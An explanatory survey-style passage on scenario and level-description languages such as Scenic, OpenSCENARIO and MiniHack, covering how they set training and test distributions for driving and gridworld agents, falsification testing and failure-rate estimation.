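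Taking a few seconds per scene is fast enough for a test set of about a thousand images, but reinforcement learning can need far more levels. At three seconds each, a million levels would take one processor about 35 days, so a project of that size would have to generate levels in parallel, reuse them or loosen the requirements.

### Cars that move

The programs so far describe a frozen moment. Since version 2, Scenic authors can also give objects behaviors, which are functions that choose actions while the simulation runs. This one makes a parked car pull out as the ego approaches:

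```
behavior PullOut():
    trigger = Range(10, 20)
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Pedestrian) < 6:
        take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* explains that all behaviors run in parallel. At each time step, Scenic sends the chosen actions to the simulator, which advances one step and returns the new positions. The parked car takes no action until the ego is within the trigger distance, then starts to follow its lane. Before each further step, Scenic checks the `interrupt` condition. If a pedestrian is within 6 m, the car pauses lane-following and brakes for one step, then resumes lane-following where it left off. Later interrupts take priority over earlier ones, so an author can make collision avoidance override everything else by putting it last.

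Scenic draws `trigger` once during the simulation, because the line runs once. A `Range` inside a loop would give a new value at every step. The ban on random branching doesn't apply inside behaviors, where `if` and `while` may depend on random values.

A program with behaviors outputs a starting scene and a policy, possibly random, for the other agents. In the terms used for the maze earlier, the scene is the starting state, and the other drivers' policy is part of the rule for what happens next, along with the simulator's physics. Two episodes from the same starting scene can therefore go differently, and a level is fully specified only once the scene, the policy and the simulator's settings are fixed.

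Requirements can also cover time. With `require always`, a condition must hold at every step, and with `require eventually`, it must hold at one step or more. Scenic discards the whole simulation if either requirement fails. This is harmless when the condition concerns only other cars, but riskier when it concerns the ego, as in Fremont and colleagues' example `require eventually ego in intersection`. If a learning agent drives the ego and the training code drops rejected simulations, the agent never gets a low return for stopping short of the intersection, because those episodes are discarded. The distribution also shifts as the agent's driving changes, even though the program stays the same. A `terminate when` statement is safer here because it ends an episode without discarding it.

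### Combining scenarios and varying a known case

An author can wrap a scenario in a named module and reuse it. For example, a module for a parked car might take the distance from the curb as an argument, and a larger scenario can then include the module twice with different distances. Modules can run in parallel or in sequence, and one can interrupt another.

A program can also choose between modules at random. The statement `do choose {RedLightRunner: 2, Jaywalker: 1, ParkedCar: 1}` gives the red-light runner twice the weight of either alternative. Scenic chooses only among the modules whose preconditions hold at that moment. If the road has no shoulder to park on, the red-light runner's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and away from a junction it's zero. The overall frequency of red-light running therefore depends on the map as well as the weights.

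Mutation defines a distribution around one exact scene, such as one in which a system failed. The programmer writes down the scene and adds `mutate taxi`, which makes Scenic add normally distributed noise to the taxi's position and heading. The default standard deviation for the heading is 5°, and `mutate taxi by 2` doubles the noise. Fremont and colleagues mutated a scene based on a picture of a single car that a detector had mistaken for three. Scenic adds the noise before it checks the requirements, so if the taxi stood close to another car, Scenic discards the draws that push it into that car, and the taxi ends up slightly farther away on average.

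### The same program under different versions

Scenic 2 treated the world as flat and every object as a box. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) explains that Scenic 2 therefore couldn't generate a robot vacuum under a table. The two boxes overlap when seen from above, so the built-in rule against collisions rejected the scene. A vacuum trained in the generated rooms would never have practiced under furniture, and the reason would not have been visible in the program.

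Scenic 3 uses exact 3D shapes, so the vacuum fits. Checking exact shapes is slow, but Vin and colleagues report that quick tests for the simple cases speed up sampling by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Scenic 3 also traces rays to determine what is visible. Scenic 2 ignored obstacles and would label a car behind a building as visible, so users had to filter these errors out of their training data by hand.

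The third big addition is requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Vin and colleagues use `require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75` to generate scenes in which a crossing car stays hidden until it's close. A similar condition on the order in which three cars enter a junction took eight lines of hand-written checking code in Scenic 2.

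Version 3.0 also changed what old programs mean. Every object now needs `new` before it, and a program without it fails with an error. Other changes take effect without warning. For example, according to Scenic's release notes, objects no longer have to be visible from the ego by default. In Scenic 2, the two lines `ego = Car` and `Car` produced scenes in which the second car was visible from the first. With `new` added, the same lines now allow the second car to be anywhere on the map, usually out of view.

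According to the notes, the default response to a simulation that breaks a requirement also changed. Scenic 2 retried up to 100 times from the same starting scene, whereas Scenic 3 draws a new scene. For example, two starting scenes might be equally likely, but one leads to an acceptable simulation half the time and the other one time in twenty. If a new scene is drawn after every failure, the first appears ten times as often as the second in the results, as the formal definition requires. With up to 100 retries, both nearly always succeed eventually, so they appear about equally often.

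The latest release on the Scenic package page is 3.1.1. The notes for Scenic 3.1.0 list an interface to the MetaDrive driving simulator, experimental support for simulated sensors, and statements that make an agent wait for a set time or until a condition holds. They also list two bug fixes that change scenes. Cars on shoulders or inside intersections used to get a heading of 0 (north) and now get the heading of the maneuver they're on. Objects also used to start with zero velocity, regardless of the speed specified in the program. In the speed-and-gap program, that bug could have left cars standing still at the start of an episode, although the program specified 5 to 15 m/s. Reproducing a training distribution therefore requires a record of the Scenic, world model and map versions along with the program.

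### Which driving languages fix the probabilities

Several other languages describe traffic scenarios, mostly for testing automated vehicles. For training, an important difference is whether a description specifies how likely each scenario is or only which scenarios are allowed.

Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues present one such language in *Paracosm* (2019). A programmer gives each open parameter an interval or a list of possible values, and a testing tool picks a value from it. Fremont and colleagues point out that the language has no probability distributions or declarative constraints such as Scenic's `require`.

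M-SDL, from the testing company Foretellix, does have constraints. In a cut-in scenario from the company's *Measurable Scenario Description Language Reference* (2020), the car under test drives at 30 to 70 km/h. Another car gets 5 to 15 m ahead of it within 1 to 5 seconds, then moves into its lane over the next 2 to 5 seconds. An author can narrow any of these ranges with a `keep` statement, and can also specify distributions. By default, each run picks a random value within each range. When constraints tie several values together, this default doesn't fully determine the distribution, since the three speed-and-gap programs above all pick random values within the allowed ranges but define different distributions.

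OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry standard from the automotive standards body ASAM, is also built on constraints. It uses the same `keep` notation, and ASAM lists Foretellix among its authors. The current version, 2.2.0, was released in March and has no built-in distribution function for parameter values (ASAM, 2026), so scenario writers who want one have to call a function written in another language. ASAM's *Annex C* gives an example of this that makes 30% of vehicles cars, 30% trucks and 40% motorcycles. It also describes built-in distributions as planned. OpenSCENARIO XML, an older related standard, puts the probabilities in a separate file. ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* describes how this file points to a scenario and holds either random distributions or fixed lists of values for it.

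| Language | What a description fixes | Source of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Scenic | A distribution over scenes | Program, world model and map |
| Paracosm | Allowed parameter values | Testing tool |
| M-SDL | Allowed scenarios, with optional distributions | Tool, unless the author specifies them |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL 2.2.0 | Allowed scenarios | Tool or an external function |

A Scenic program can declare external parameters, which Fremont and colleagues note need not have a fixed distribution. A separate tool called VerifAI picks their values and can use the results of earlier simulations to search for values that make the system fail. A Scenic program with external parameters therefore leaves part of its distribution to a tool, as an M-SDL file does.

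### Consequences for testing and training

Some tests need only the set of allowed scenarios. An engineer looking for any scenario that causes a crash can search that set, and the likelihood of each scenario affects only the speed of the search. M-SDL suits this kind of work. Users can mark parameters for measurement, and the tool then collects their values from many runs and helps engineers identify scenarios that need more testing.

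Estimating how often a system fails does require probabilities, because the failure rate depends on the distribution of scenes. Suppose a driving system crashes in every scene above 12.5 m/s and in no others. Its crash rate would be 6.3%, 25% and 3.4% under the three speed-and-gap programs, although all three allow the same scenes.

Training by average return also needs a probability for every level, because the average is undefined without one. If a description gives only the set of allowed levels, the tool's sampler completes the task specification by setting the probabilities, so two tools that follow the standard could train different policies from the same file. The choice of probabilities can also affect which goal an agent learns. Suppose the true goal and a proxy goal require different driving only above 12.5 m/s, and training tolerates an average loss of 5%. Levels above that speed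 make up 3.4% of the total under the third program, and a theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can then pass training. The theorem doesn't establish this for the other two programs.

Leaving out the probabilities has some advantages. An author often has good reasons for a range but none for a uniform distribution over it, and `Range(5, 15)` makes the uniform distribution look deliberate even when it is a guess. A constraint file avoids this. It also gives enough information for training methods that target the worst allowed level instead of the average one, since the worst case depends only on which levels are allowed. Ordinary training still needs probabilities, and they are easy to overlook when they come from a sampler's default settings.

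## What scenario programs have achieved in training and testing

Most published experiments with scenario programs concern driving. The best-known early ones trained an image recognizer rather than an agent that acts, but they show how much the training distribution matters, because the researchers changed only the mix of scenes and kept the network and the amount of data fixed.

### Changing a car detector's training images

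Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around the cars in an image. They generated 1,000 training images from each of four very general Scenic programs, for scenes with one to four cars. They then measured precision, the share of the network's boxes that match a car, and recall, the share of cars that the network finds.

On new images from the same four programs, precision was 83.1%. Fremont and colleagues then fixed the time and weather in the programs to get two narrower test sets. Precision was 85.7% at noon in sunshine but 72.8% at midnight in rain. Recall stayed between 92% and 95% in all three tests, so on rainy nights the detector still found most of the cars but drew more boxes that matched no car. Rain is less likely than sunshine in the default weather distribution, which may explain the lower precision.

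In a second experiment, Fremont and colleagues trained a detector on 5,000 images from an existing dataset of regular screenshots, taken while the game's own drivers roamed. The detector was less precise when one car partly hid another, so they wrote a short program to generate such scenes, replaced a random 5% of the training images with its output, and trained again.

| Training images | Precision, original test | Recall, original test | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
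|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from the old dataset | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| 5% replaced | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

These are averages over eight training runs. The gain of 6.1 points in precision is no larger than the margion on the baseline, so a single pair of runs might not have shown it. Performance on the original test did not drop. The old dataset already contained many overlapping cars, so the new images made an existing difficulty more common rather than introducing a new one.

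### Turning one mistake into a scenario

The detector trained on generic scenes mistook one car, seen from behind at a slight angle, for three. A single image isn't enough to identify which feature caused the error, so Fremont and colleagues wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each.

Precision on the original picture was 33.3%, since one box in three was right. Varying the car's model and color raised precision to 80.3%, while varying only the background raised it to 50.5%. Later rounds varied other combinations. When the car stayed close to the camera, precision remained between 52% and 59% even if its model changed, so closeness was evidently part of the problem.

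They then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images in three different ways and compared the results on a generic test set:

- Images of any single car close to the camera raised precision from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall slipped from 92.7% to 91.6%.
- Images of a close car seen at a shallow angle raised precision to 84.0%.
- Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the misread picture lowered it to 78.7%.

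All three replacements targeted the same mistake, and the broadest worked best. Fremont and colleagues suspect that the copies made the detector overfit to one image. The scenario program helped because its author could specify what the failures had in common and leave everything else unspecified.

### Searching for failures

Testers can check a detector one image at a time. A driving system's errors develop over a whole simulation, so testers look for runs in which it breaks a rule, a search called falsification. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, introduced the toolkit for this and related tasks. A search goes as follows:

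1. The tester writes a specification in temporal logic, such as "the distance to the crossing car is always greater than 5 m".
2. A sampler picks values for the Scenic program's open parameters.
3. The simulator runs the scenario with the system under test at the wheel, and VerifAI records what happens.
4. VerifAI computes a robustness value $\rho$, which measures how far the run was from breaking the specification.
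5. VerifAI files the run as safe or unsafe, and the sampler can use $\rho$ to pick the next values.

For the example specification, with $d(t)$ as the distance at time $t$,

$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 5$$

If the distances in a run are 9, 6, 4.2 and 7 m, then $\rho = -0.8$ and the run violates the specification. A run that never gets closer than 5.3 m has $\rho = 0.3$, so it passes, but nearby parameter values are worth trying. In more complicated specifications, the value of "A and B" is the smaller of the values of A and B, and the value of "eventually A" is the largest value of A over time.

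The sampler may draw from the Scenic program's distribution or use cross-entropy optimization, which starts from such a distribution and repeatedly shifts it toward values that tended to cause failures. Cross-entropy optimization finds failures faster, but its runs no longer follow the distribution the author wrote.

Fremont and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to test a simple agent that plans and steers but has no perception component. In the scenario, the agent turns right at an intersection as its light goes green, and a crossing car runs the red light. The scenario varies the intersection, the crossing car's speed (5 to 12 m/s), and the distance between the cars when the light changes (10 to 20 m). VerifAI ran 2,000 simulations on each of two maps and checked them against the 5 m specification above. About 21% of the simulations violated it on one map and 17% on the other.

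The distance at which the light changed affected failures most. Fremont and colleagues place most failures at 15 to 25 m, but they give the upper limit as 20 m, so one of these figures must be wrong. The agent also failed most often at intersections with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 m, where both cars tended to merge into the same lane at once. This merging conflict arose from choosing the intersection at random and was not written into the program.

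### From simulation to a test track

A simulated failure may come from the simulator rather than the car. To check for this, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a real car on a California test track and in a detailed simulation of the same track. In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. The program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian, measured between their centers.

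Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% violated the specification. The team chose two of the violations, three safe cases that came close to failing, and two cases that were safe by a wide margin, then tested these seven on the track with a pedestrian dummy, in 23 runs in total. Cases that had failed in simulation produced unsafe behavior in 5 of 8 runs, including one collision. Cases that had passed were safe in 14 of 15 runs. The exception was a near miss in which the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

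Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half for about 25 runs, so choosing cases well matters a lot. The study is too small to support many other conclusions. In one case, the minimum distance varied from 3 to 14 meters between runs, partly because someone had to start the dummy by hand. When the team simulated four of the track runs again, the worst deviations between real and simulated paths were about 5 to 11 meters or seconds. They concluded that the simulation wasn't yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

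Developers can check simulated perception failures more cheaply against recorded road data. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that finds real images matching a Scenic program, so that developers can test whether a detector also fails on them. An image matches if the program could have generated the positions and headings in its labels. In a trial on 700 images and five scenarios, the algorithm found every image that three people had agreed on and several they had missed. It also returned eight wrong images because the dataset's labels were inaccurate. For one scenario, a car cutting in from the right, neither the people nor the algorithm found a match, so developers could not have used these images to confirm a simulated failure there.

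### Training soccer agents

*Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is the main study of agents that learn from reward rather than, like detectors, from labeled pictures. In it, Azad, Kim and colleagues connected Scenic to Google Research Football, a soccer simulator, and published 32 scenarios. The agent gets a reward of +1 when its team scores and −1 when its team concedes.

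Azad and colleagues tested generalization by changing the starting positions while keeping the formations and behaviors the same. One agent that had reached an average goal difference of about 0.6 in an attack from one side of the field failed when the same attack began on the other side. Scores dropped noticeably in most attacking scenarios but much less in several defensive ones. Azad and colleagues suspect this is because the defensive scenarios had wider ranges of starting positions. That is plausible, but attack and defense differ in many other ways, so a cleaner experiment would train agents on the same attack with narrow and wide ranges.

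The low score on the mirrored attack also doesn't show what the agent had learned. It may have been unable to pass and shoot from unfamiliar positions, or it may have moved competently to the spot it had shot from in training, which would be goal misgeneralization.

Training on a targeted scenario can improve a skill that an agent lacks. An agent that came with the simulator won its full training games by an average of 6.99 goals. Azad and colleagues wrote a scenario with two unmarked teammates near the opponent's goal, and the agent's average goal difference fell to 0.1. After they trained it further on a mirror image of that scenario, its average on the original rose to 0.67. A full-game score after this extra training would show whether the agent had become worse at other parts of the game.

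Azad and colleagues also used Scenic to write policies for the agent's own player. One has the player run toward the goal and shoot when it gets near, or earlier if the goalkeeper comes within seven meters. For each of five hard scenarios, they used such a policy to generate 8,000 samples of play. New agents first learned to imitate the samples and then trained on reward as usual. These agents did clearly better than agents without demonstrations in three scenarios and about as well in the other two. The demonstrations changed the starting point for training on reward, which can also affect which of several high-scoring policies an agent ends up with. The reward and the distribution of games stayed the same.

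In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) choose where training episodes start according to how uncertain the policy's safety is, without using a scenario language. They train a policy, sample 1,000 of its runs, and fit two boundaries around the states that seem safe, one cautious and one generous. Training then continues from starting states that tend to lead into the zone between the boundaries. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, the bounds on the probability of breaking a safety constraint narrowed from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18, compared with 0.20–0.45 after the same amount of ordinary training. The method assumes that runs sampled during training represent those in deployment. Even if they do, an upper bound of 0.18 still allows nearly one run in five to break the constraint.

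### Ranked rules

A single distance threshold covers little of what people want from a driver. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) pairs Scenic programs with 19 rules in ranked groups, from avoiding collisions down to passenger comfort. Breaking a rule adds $2^m$ to a run's error value, where $m$ is the number of lower-ranked rules, so breaking one rule adds more than breaking all the rules ranked below it.

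With a default ranking, the rules matched human preferences on 80.9% of pairs of driving paths, while the typical individual agreed with the group about 84% of the time. But the right ranking depended on the scenario. When pedestrians walked up close to the car, people mostly wanted it to hold its course, while the default ranking favored swerving to keep a distance.

The benchmark has 200 common scenarios, which an algorithm selected to cover many combinations of maneuvers. It also has 27 near-accident scenarios, which a language model converted from California collision reports into Scenic programs, with minor human corrections. Chang and colleagues used VerifAI to test two agents, a hand-written planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with 30 simulations per scenario. The error values range from 0 (no rules broken) to 1 (all rules broken).

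| Scenarios | Average error, planner | Average error, learned policy | Runs with a broken rule, planner | Runs with a broken rule, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 | 76.6% | 96.9% |
| Common, with pedestrians | 0.124 | 0.161 | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 | 99.3% | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 | 98.0% | 92.7% |

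The planner has the lower average error in common scenarios, while the learned policy does in near-accidents, so which is better overall depends on the mix of the two scenario types. With vehicles only, the learned policy is better once near-accidents make up more than about 3% of scenarios. That figure is rough because the search steered each agent toward its own failures. The percentages on the right count every run that breaks any rule, so high values don't mean that these agents nearly always crash.

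### What a failure rate means

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure per scenario as

$$\theta = \int I(x)\,P(x)\,dx$$

where $I(x)$ is 1 if the system fails in scenario $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the deployment distribution. A tester who draws scenarios from another distribution $q$ measures the same integral with $q$ in place of $P$.

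Every simulation in the CARLA study contained a driver running a red light, so the 21% is the violation rate in such encounters. If one right turn in 10,000 involved such a driver, under conditions like those in the program, these encounters would account for 21 violations per million right turns. The study gives no information about the other 9,999 turns in each 10,000.

Finding more failures doesn't always make a system much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the bugs would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. Fixing many of those may help less than fixing one that appears every five years. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a competency test that checks whether a vehicle can avoid a collision in every possible situation within a scenario,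 rather than estimating a crash rate.

Over-representing rare cases can help in training, which produces a policy or a detector rather than an estimate. Rare cases otherwise have little influence on the average that training improves. Overlap between cars is visible in an image, so a detector can get better at images with overlapping cars without changing its output on the rest.

The benefit is less certain when the rare feature is hidden, like the cheese the mouse couldn't see. A driver at a green light often can't tell whether a crossing car will stop. If half the training episodes contain a red-light runner, the policy with the best average return may be to wait at every green light.

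For an estimate of risk, the exaggeration is simply an error unless the tester corrects it. Suppose a system fails in 10% of scenes with overlapping cars and in 1% of others, and overlaps make up 1% of real scenes. Its true failure rate is 1.09%. A test set with overlaps in half its scenes gives 5.5%. Importance sampling removes the bias by weighting each of the $n$ test scenes:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

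Among 1,000 test scenes, one would expect 50 failures with overlaps, each weighted 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and 5 without, each weighted 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weights sum to 10.9, and dividing by 1,000 gives 1.09% again. But the five failures without overlaps contribute 9.9 of the 10.9, so this test set would give a noisy estimate. Over-representing hard scenes makes an estimate more precise only if those scenes account for much of the real risk.

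Sampling more heavily where failures are likely can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tested a car that must brake behind another and reports a failure probability of 0.00845, with the failures concentrated in a small region. Halving the error took about four times as many runs with plain sampling, but only about twice as many with importance sampling.

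A scenario program with explicit probabilities supplies $q$, unless a search has shifted it. $P$ has to come from real traffic data. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, argues that predefined scenarios give unreliable crash rates because their frequencies don't match those of natural driving. The simulator starts from realistic traffic, makes risky interactions more likely, and corrects for the change.

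The correction also needs test scenes that cover the situations that matter. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 runs on each of four pieces of road, such as a straight stretch and an intersection, and reused them to estimate how often a car would obey a rule on longer routes. A car enters an intersection differently after a straight road than in an isolated test, so they weighted each run by how likely its starting state was on the longer route. For one rule about driving too slowly, the estimate for a straight road followed by an intersection was 70.7%, against 67.5% in direct simulation. Most of their 28 comparisons were similarly close, but one was off by 11.6 points, which they attribute to too little overlap between the starting states in the isolated tests and those on the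 full route.

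## Level-description languages for gridworlds and roguelike games

Much of the research on how agents generalize uses gridworlds and roguelikes, because simple games can generate new levels with far less computation than a driving simulator. In a gridworld, everything sits on the squares of a grid. In a roguelike, the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, usually also on a grid.

The developers of NetHack, one of the oldest roguelikes, created a small language called the des-file format to describe its levels. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk et al., 2021) introduced MiniHack, a toolkit that turns these files into training environments. A level designer can use more than 580 types of monsters and 450 items without programming their behavior, because the game already implements it.

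### A des-file, line by line

The file below is a smaller variant of a hide-and-seek level in MiniHack's *Description files*. The agent has to reach a staircase while avoiding a much stronger monster.

```
 1  MAZE: "hide", ' '
 2  GEOMETRY: center,center
 3  MAP
 4  .........
 5  .........
 6  .........
 7  .........
 8  .........
 9  ENDMAP
10  REGION: (0,0,8,4), lit, "ordinary"
11  REPLACE_TERRAIN: (0,0,8,4), '.', 'C', 33%
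12  REPLACE_TERRAIN: (0,0,8,4), '.', 'T', 25%
13  TERRAIN: randline (0,0),(8,4), 5, '.'
14  TERRAIN: randline (0,4),(8,0), 5, '.'
15  $corner = { (8,4),(0,4),(8,0) }
16  SHUFFLE: $corner
17  MONSTER: 'D', $corner[0], hostile
18  STAIR: $corner[1], down
19  OBJECT: '%', random
20  BRANCH: (0,0,0,0),(1,1,1,1)
```

Lines 1 to 10 draw the same lit room of 9 by 5 floor squares in every level. In the other type of des-file, the author lists rooms, and the engine places them and digs corridors between them.

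Line 11 turns each floor square into a cloud with 33% probability. Clouds block the view but not movement. Line 12 then turns each remaining floor square into a tree, which blocks both, with 25% probability. Since a third of the squares are already clouds, only about 17% of the room becomes trees (0.67 × 0.25). Lines 13 and 14 clear two wandering paths between opposite corners, so every corner can be reached.

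Lines 15 to 18 shuffle three corners, then put a dragon in the first and the staircase in the second. All six arrangements are equally likely. The dragon and the staircase never share a corner, whereas two independent draws would put them together a third of the time. An agent that has learned never to enter a dragon's corner therefore loses no reward in training, but it would fail if someone later put the staircase under the dragon.

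Line 19 adds a food item at a random place. Line 20 fixes the agent's starting square. Its command takes two regions, and the agent starts somewhere in the first but outside the second. According to the tutorial in MiniHack's *des-file format*, the agent starts at a random location without this line.

The language also has loops, variables, dice and conditions. `IF[50%]` runs a block of commands half the time, and `2d6` rolls two six-sided dice and adds them. A condition such as `IF[2d6 < 7]` holds for 15 of the 36 possible rolls, or about 42% of the time.

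### What the engine and the settings add

The level compiler translates the text into a binary file, which the game loads, according to NetHackWiki's *des-file format*. The file stores the random choices as instructions, which the engine carries out each time it builds the level. MiniHack wraps the game in Gymnasium, a standard Python interface between agents and environments, and each reset builds a new level.

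The engine also makes choices that the author left open, such as the kind of dragon and the kind of food in the file above. If line 17 had `random` in place of `'D'`, the engine would pick from all monsters by NetHack's own rules, which favor common monsters and exclude those too strong for the current depth. The resulting distribution would therefore not be uniform.

The command `MAZEWALK` carves a random maze. According to NetHackWiki, if the author's maps cover less than 90% of the level, the engine also adds minotaurs, traps and items to the mazes, even though the level file doesn't specify them.

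MiniHack's reference pages list settings in the Python code that change the levels further, including the character, the time limit and whether new monsters appear during play. Navigation tasks use a rogue and stop after 100 steps by default, while tasks about using objects use a caveman and stop after 250. The same monster may be harmless to one character and deadly to the other, and an agent can reach a staircase 110 steps away only in the object tasks. By default, MiniHack turns off the pet and the random arrival of monsters, both of which are normal in NetHack.

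The code can also supply a list of seeds. Training then draws evenly from the levels those seeds produce, so the frequencies in training only approximate the percentages in the file. With 200 seeds, a feature with a probability of 1% has a 13% chance of appearing in no training level.

Level designers who prefer Python can use a class that writes the des-file for them, but some functions in MiniHack's *level generator* behave unexpectedly. In a des-file, `OBJECT:'%', random` places some kind of food. The Python call `add_object(symbol="%")` looks equivalent, but it ignores the symbol if no name is given and places any kind of object. Another function sets a rectangle in which the agent may start but always excludes square (0,0), so the agent never starts in the top left corner, even if the rectangle covers a whole open room.

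### Rewards outside the level file

A des-file doesn't define the reward. By default, the agent gets +1 for reaching a staircase down, which ends the episode. MiniHack's *Reward Function* lists a penalty of 0.01 for each step that doesn't advance the game's clock, such as walking into a wall, but Samvelyan and colleagues used 0.001 in their own experiments. A hundred such steps cancel the reward for success at 0.01 but reduce it by only a tenth at 0.001.

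To reward something else, an author attaches values to events through a separate object called the reward manager. For example, eating an apple can be worth +1, wielding a dagger +2 and standing on a sink −1. The author also chooses which events end the episode. In MiniHack's code, one switch makes a group of events sufficient for ending the episode, and another makes it necessary.

The rule for ending an episode can change the best policy without changing any reward. In the apple and dagger example in MiniHack's documentation, either event ends the episode. Samvelyan and colleagues describe a nearly identical example in which, by default, the agent must complete both. If both items are close by, an agent under the first rule should take the dagger and ignore the apple, for a return of 2, while an agent under the second should use both, for a return of 3.

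Keeping the reward separate lets a researcher change the goal without changing the levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do in their formal model. For example, a researcher could score the same hide-and-seek runs once for reaching the stairs and once for avoiding the dragon.

The separation isn't complete, though, because the default reward depends on a staircase, and the des-file sets the staircase's location. Line 18 of the example therefore determines where an agent can earn reward, even though the word "reward" does not appear in the file.

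### Other ways to divide the work

The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) puts the rules into the description too. One file lists the kinds of objects, what happens when two collide, and how the game ends. The rules assign points to collisions, so they also define the reward. A second file draws the map with one character per square. VGDL can make an object's movements random, but each map has one fixed layout, so the distribution of layouts depends on which map files someone supplies. In Griddly, a newer and faster system, users also declare the objects, rules, rewards and maps.

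VGDL gives authors more control than MiniHack does, but an author who wants lava that kills, or a potion that makes the player float, has to write those rules first. Samvelyan and colleagues built MiniHack on NetHack to avoid that work. An author can read every rule of a small VGDL game in one place, while a MiniHack level also depends on rules that NetHack has accumulated over decades and that no single des-file shows.

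MiniGrid, a widely used collection of small gridworld tasks, builds each level with a Python function instead of a level language. The function can make any random choice that Python allows. Each level has a mission, a sentence that the agent receives along with its view of the grid. In *Key Corridor*, the agent has to pick up an object behind a locked door, and the key is hidden in another room. The mission names the object but does not mention the key.

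Procgen offers the fewest controls. A user picks one of its 16 games, a range of seeds and a difficulty mode. The games are written in C++, and a user must edit that code to move the goal or change how often an object appears. Researchers later did this to make versions with misleading cues.

#### XLand

In most of these testbeds, the levels vary but the goal stays the same. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind, 2021) describes XLand, a 3D world that varies both. It contains movable objects and, often, other players. A goal combines simple statements, such as "be near the purple cube" or "hold the yellow sphere", with "and", "or" and "not". The agent sees its goal and gets a reward on every step when the goal is true.

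Drawing each level's goal at random penalizes many proxy goals. Suppose each level contains five objects, and each is equally likely to be the goal. An agent that always goes to the same object, such as the yellow sphere, then fails in about four out of five levels, and those levels distinguish it from an agent that pursues the intended goal. If the yellow sphere were always the goal, the agent would succeed in every level.

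DeepMind's final agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They earned some reward on every randomly generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for humans. They also made progress on hand-written games they had not trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. But earning some reward is a low bar, and the test goals were built from the same basic statements as the training goals. The results show that the agents could follow new combinations of those statements, but not how they would treat a goal that the statements can't express.

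The agents also acted less deliberately than their scores might suggest. DeepMind observed that when an agent didn't know what to do, it often moved objects around until the goal came true, then stopped. This works well where few actions do lasting harm, but it would work poorly in NetHack, where a single step into lava is fatal.

A later version, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), added rules about objects, such as that two objects turn into a third when they touch. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment over several attempts at the same task. DeepMind's agents learned to do this in new tasks about as quickly as human players.

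*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a two-dimensional grid that runs on graphics processors. Its task sampler works backward from a goal, such as placing a ball next to a key. It may replace the ball with two other objects and a rule that combines them into a ball. It can repeat this for the new objects, then add objects and rules that the goal doesn't require. Working backward ensures that there is a recipe for the goal, but an agent that uses up the wrong object may still be unable to finish.

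#### How they compare

| Testbed | What an author declares | Explicit probabilities | Reward in the description | Speed | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniHack | Maps, contents and random choices | Yes, except where the engine chooses | No, set separately | About 10% faster than Procgen | Community repository |
| VGDL | Objects, rules and fixed maps | For events, not maps | Yes | Slow in its Java version | Original Python library unsupported by 2021 |
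| Griddly | Objects, rules and maps | For events, not maps | Yes | About 10 times MiniHack in simple games | Open source |
| MiniGrid | Anything Python can build | No, implicit in code | In the same program | Light, runs in Python | Farama Foundation |
| XLand | Worlds, players and goals | In the sampler's code | Yes, as the goal | Heavy, 3D physics | Not released |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Goals, object rules and objects | In the sampler's code | Yes, as the goal | Millions of steps per second | Open source |
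| Procgen | Game, seeds and difficulty | No, implicit in code | No, fixed in each game | Thousands of steps per second per core | Open source |

The speed comparisons with MiniHack come from Samvelyan and colleagues (2021), who note that Griddly's advantage might shrink if its rules were as complex as NetHack's.

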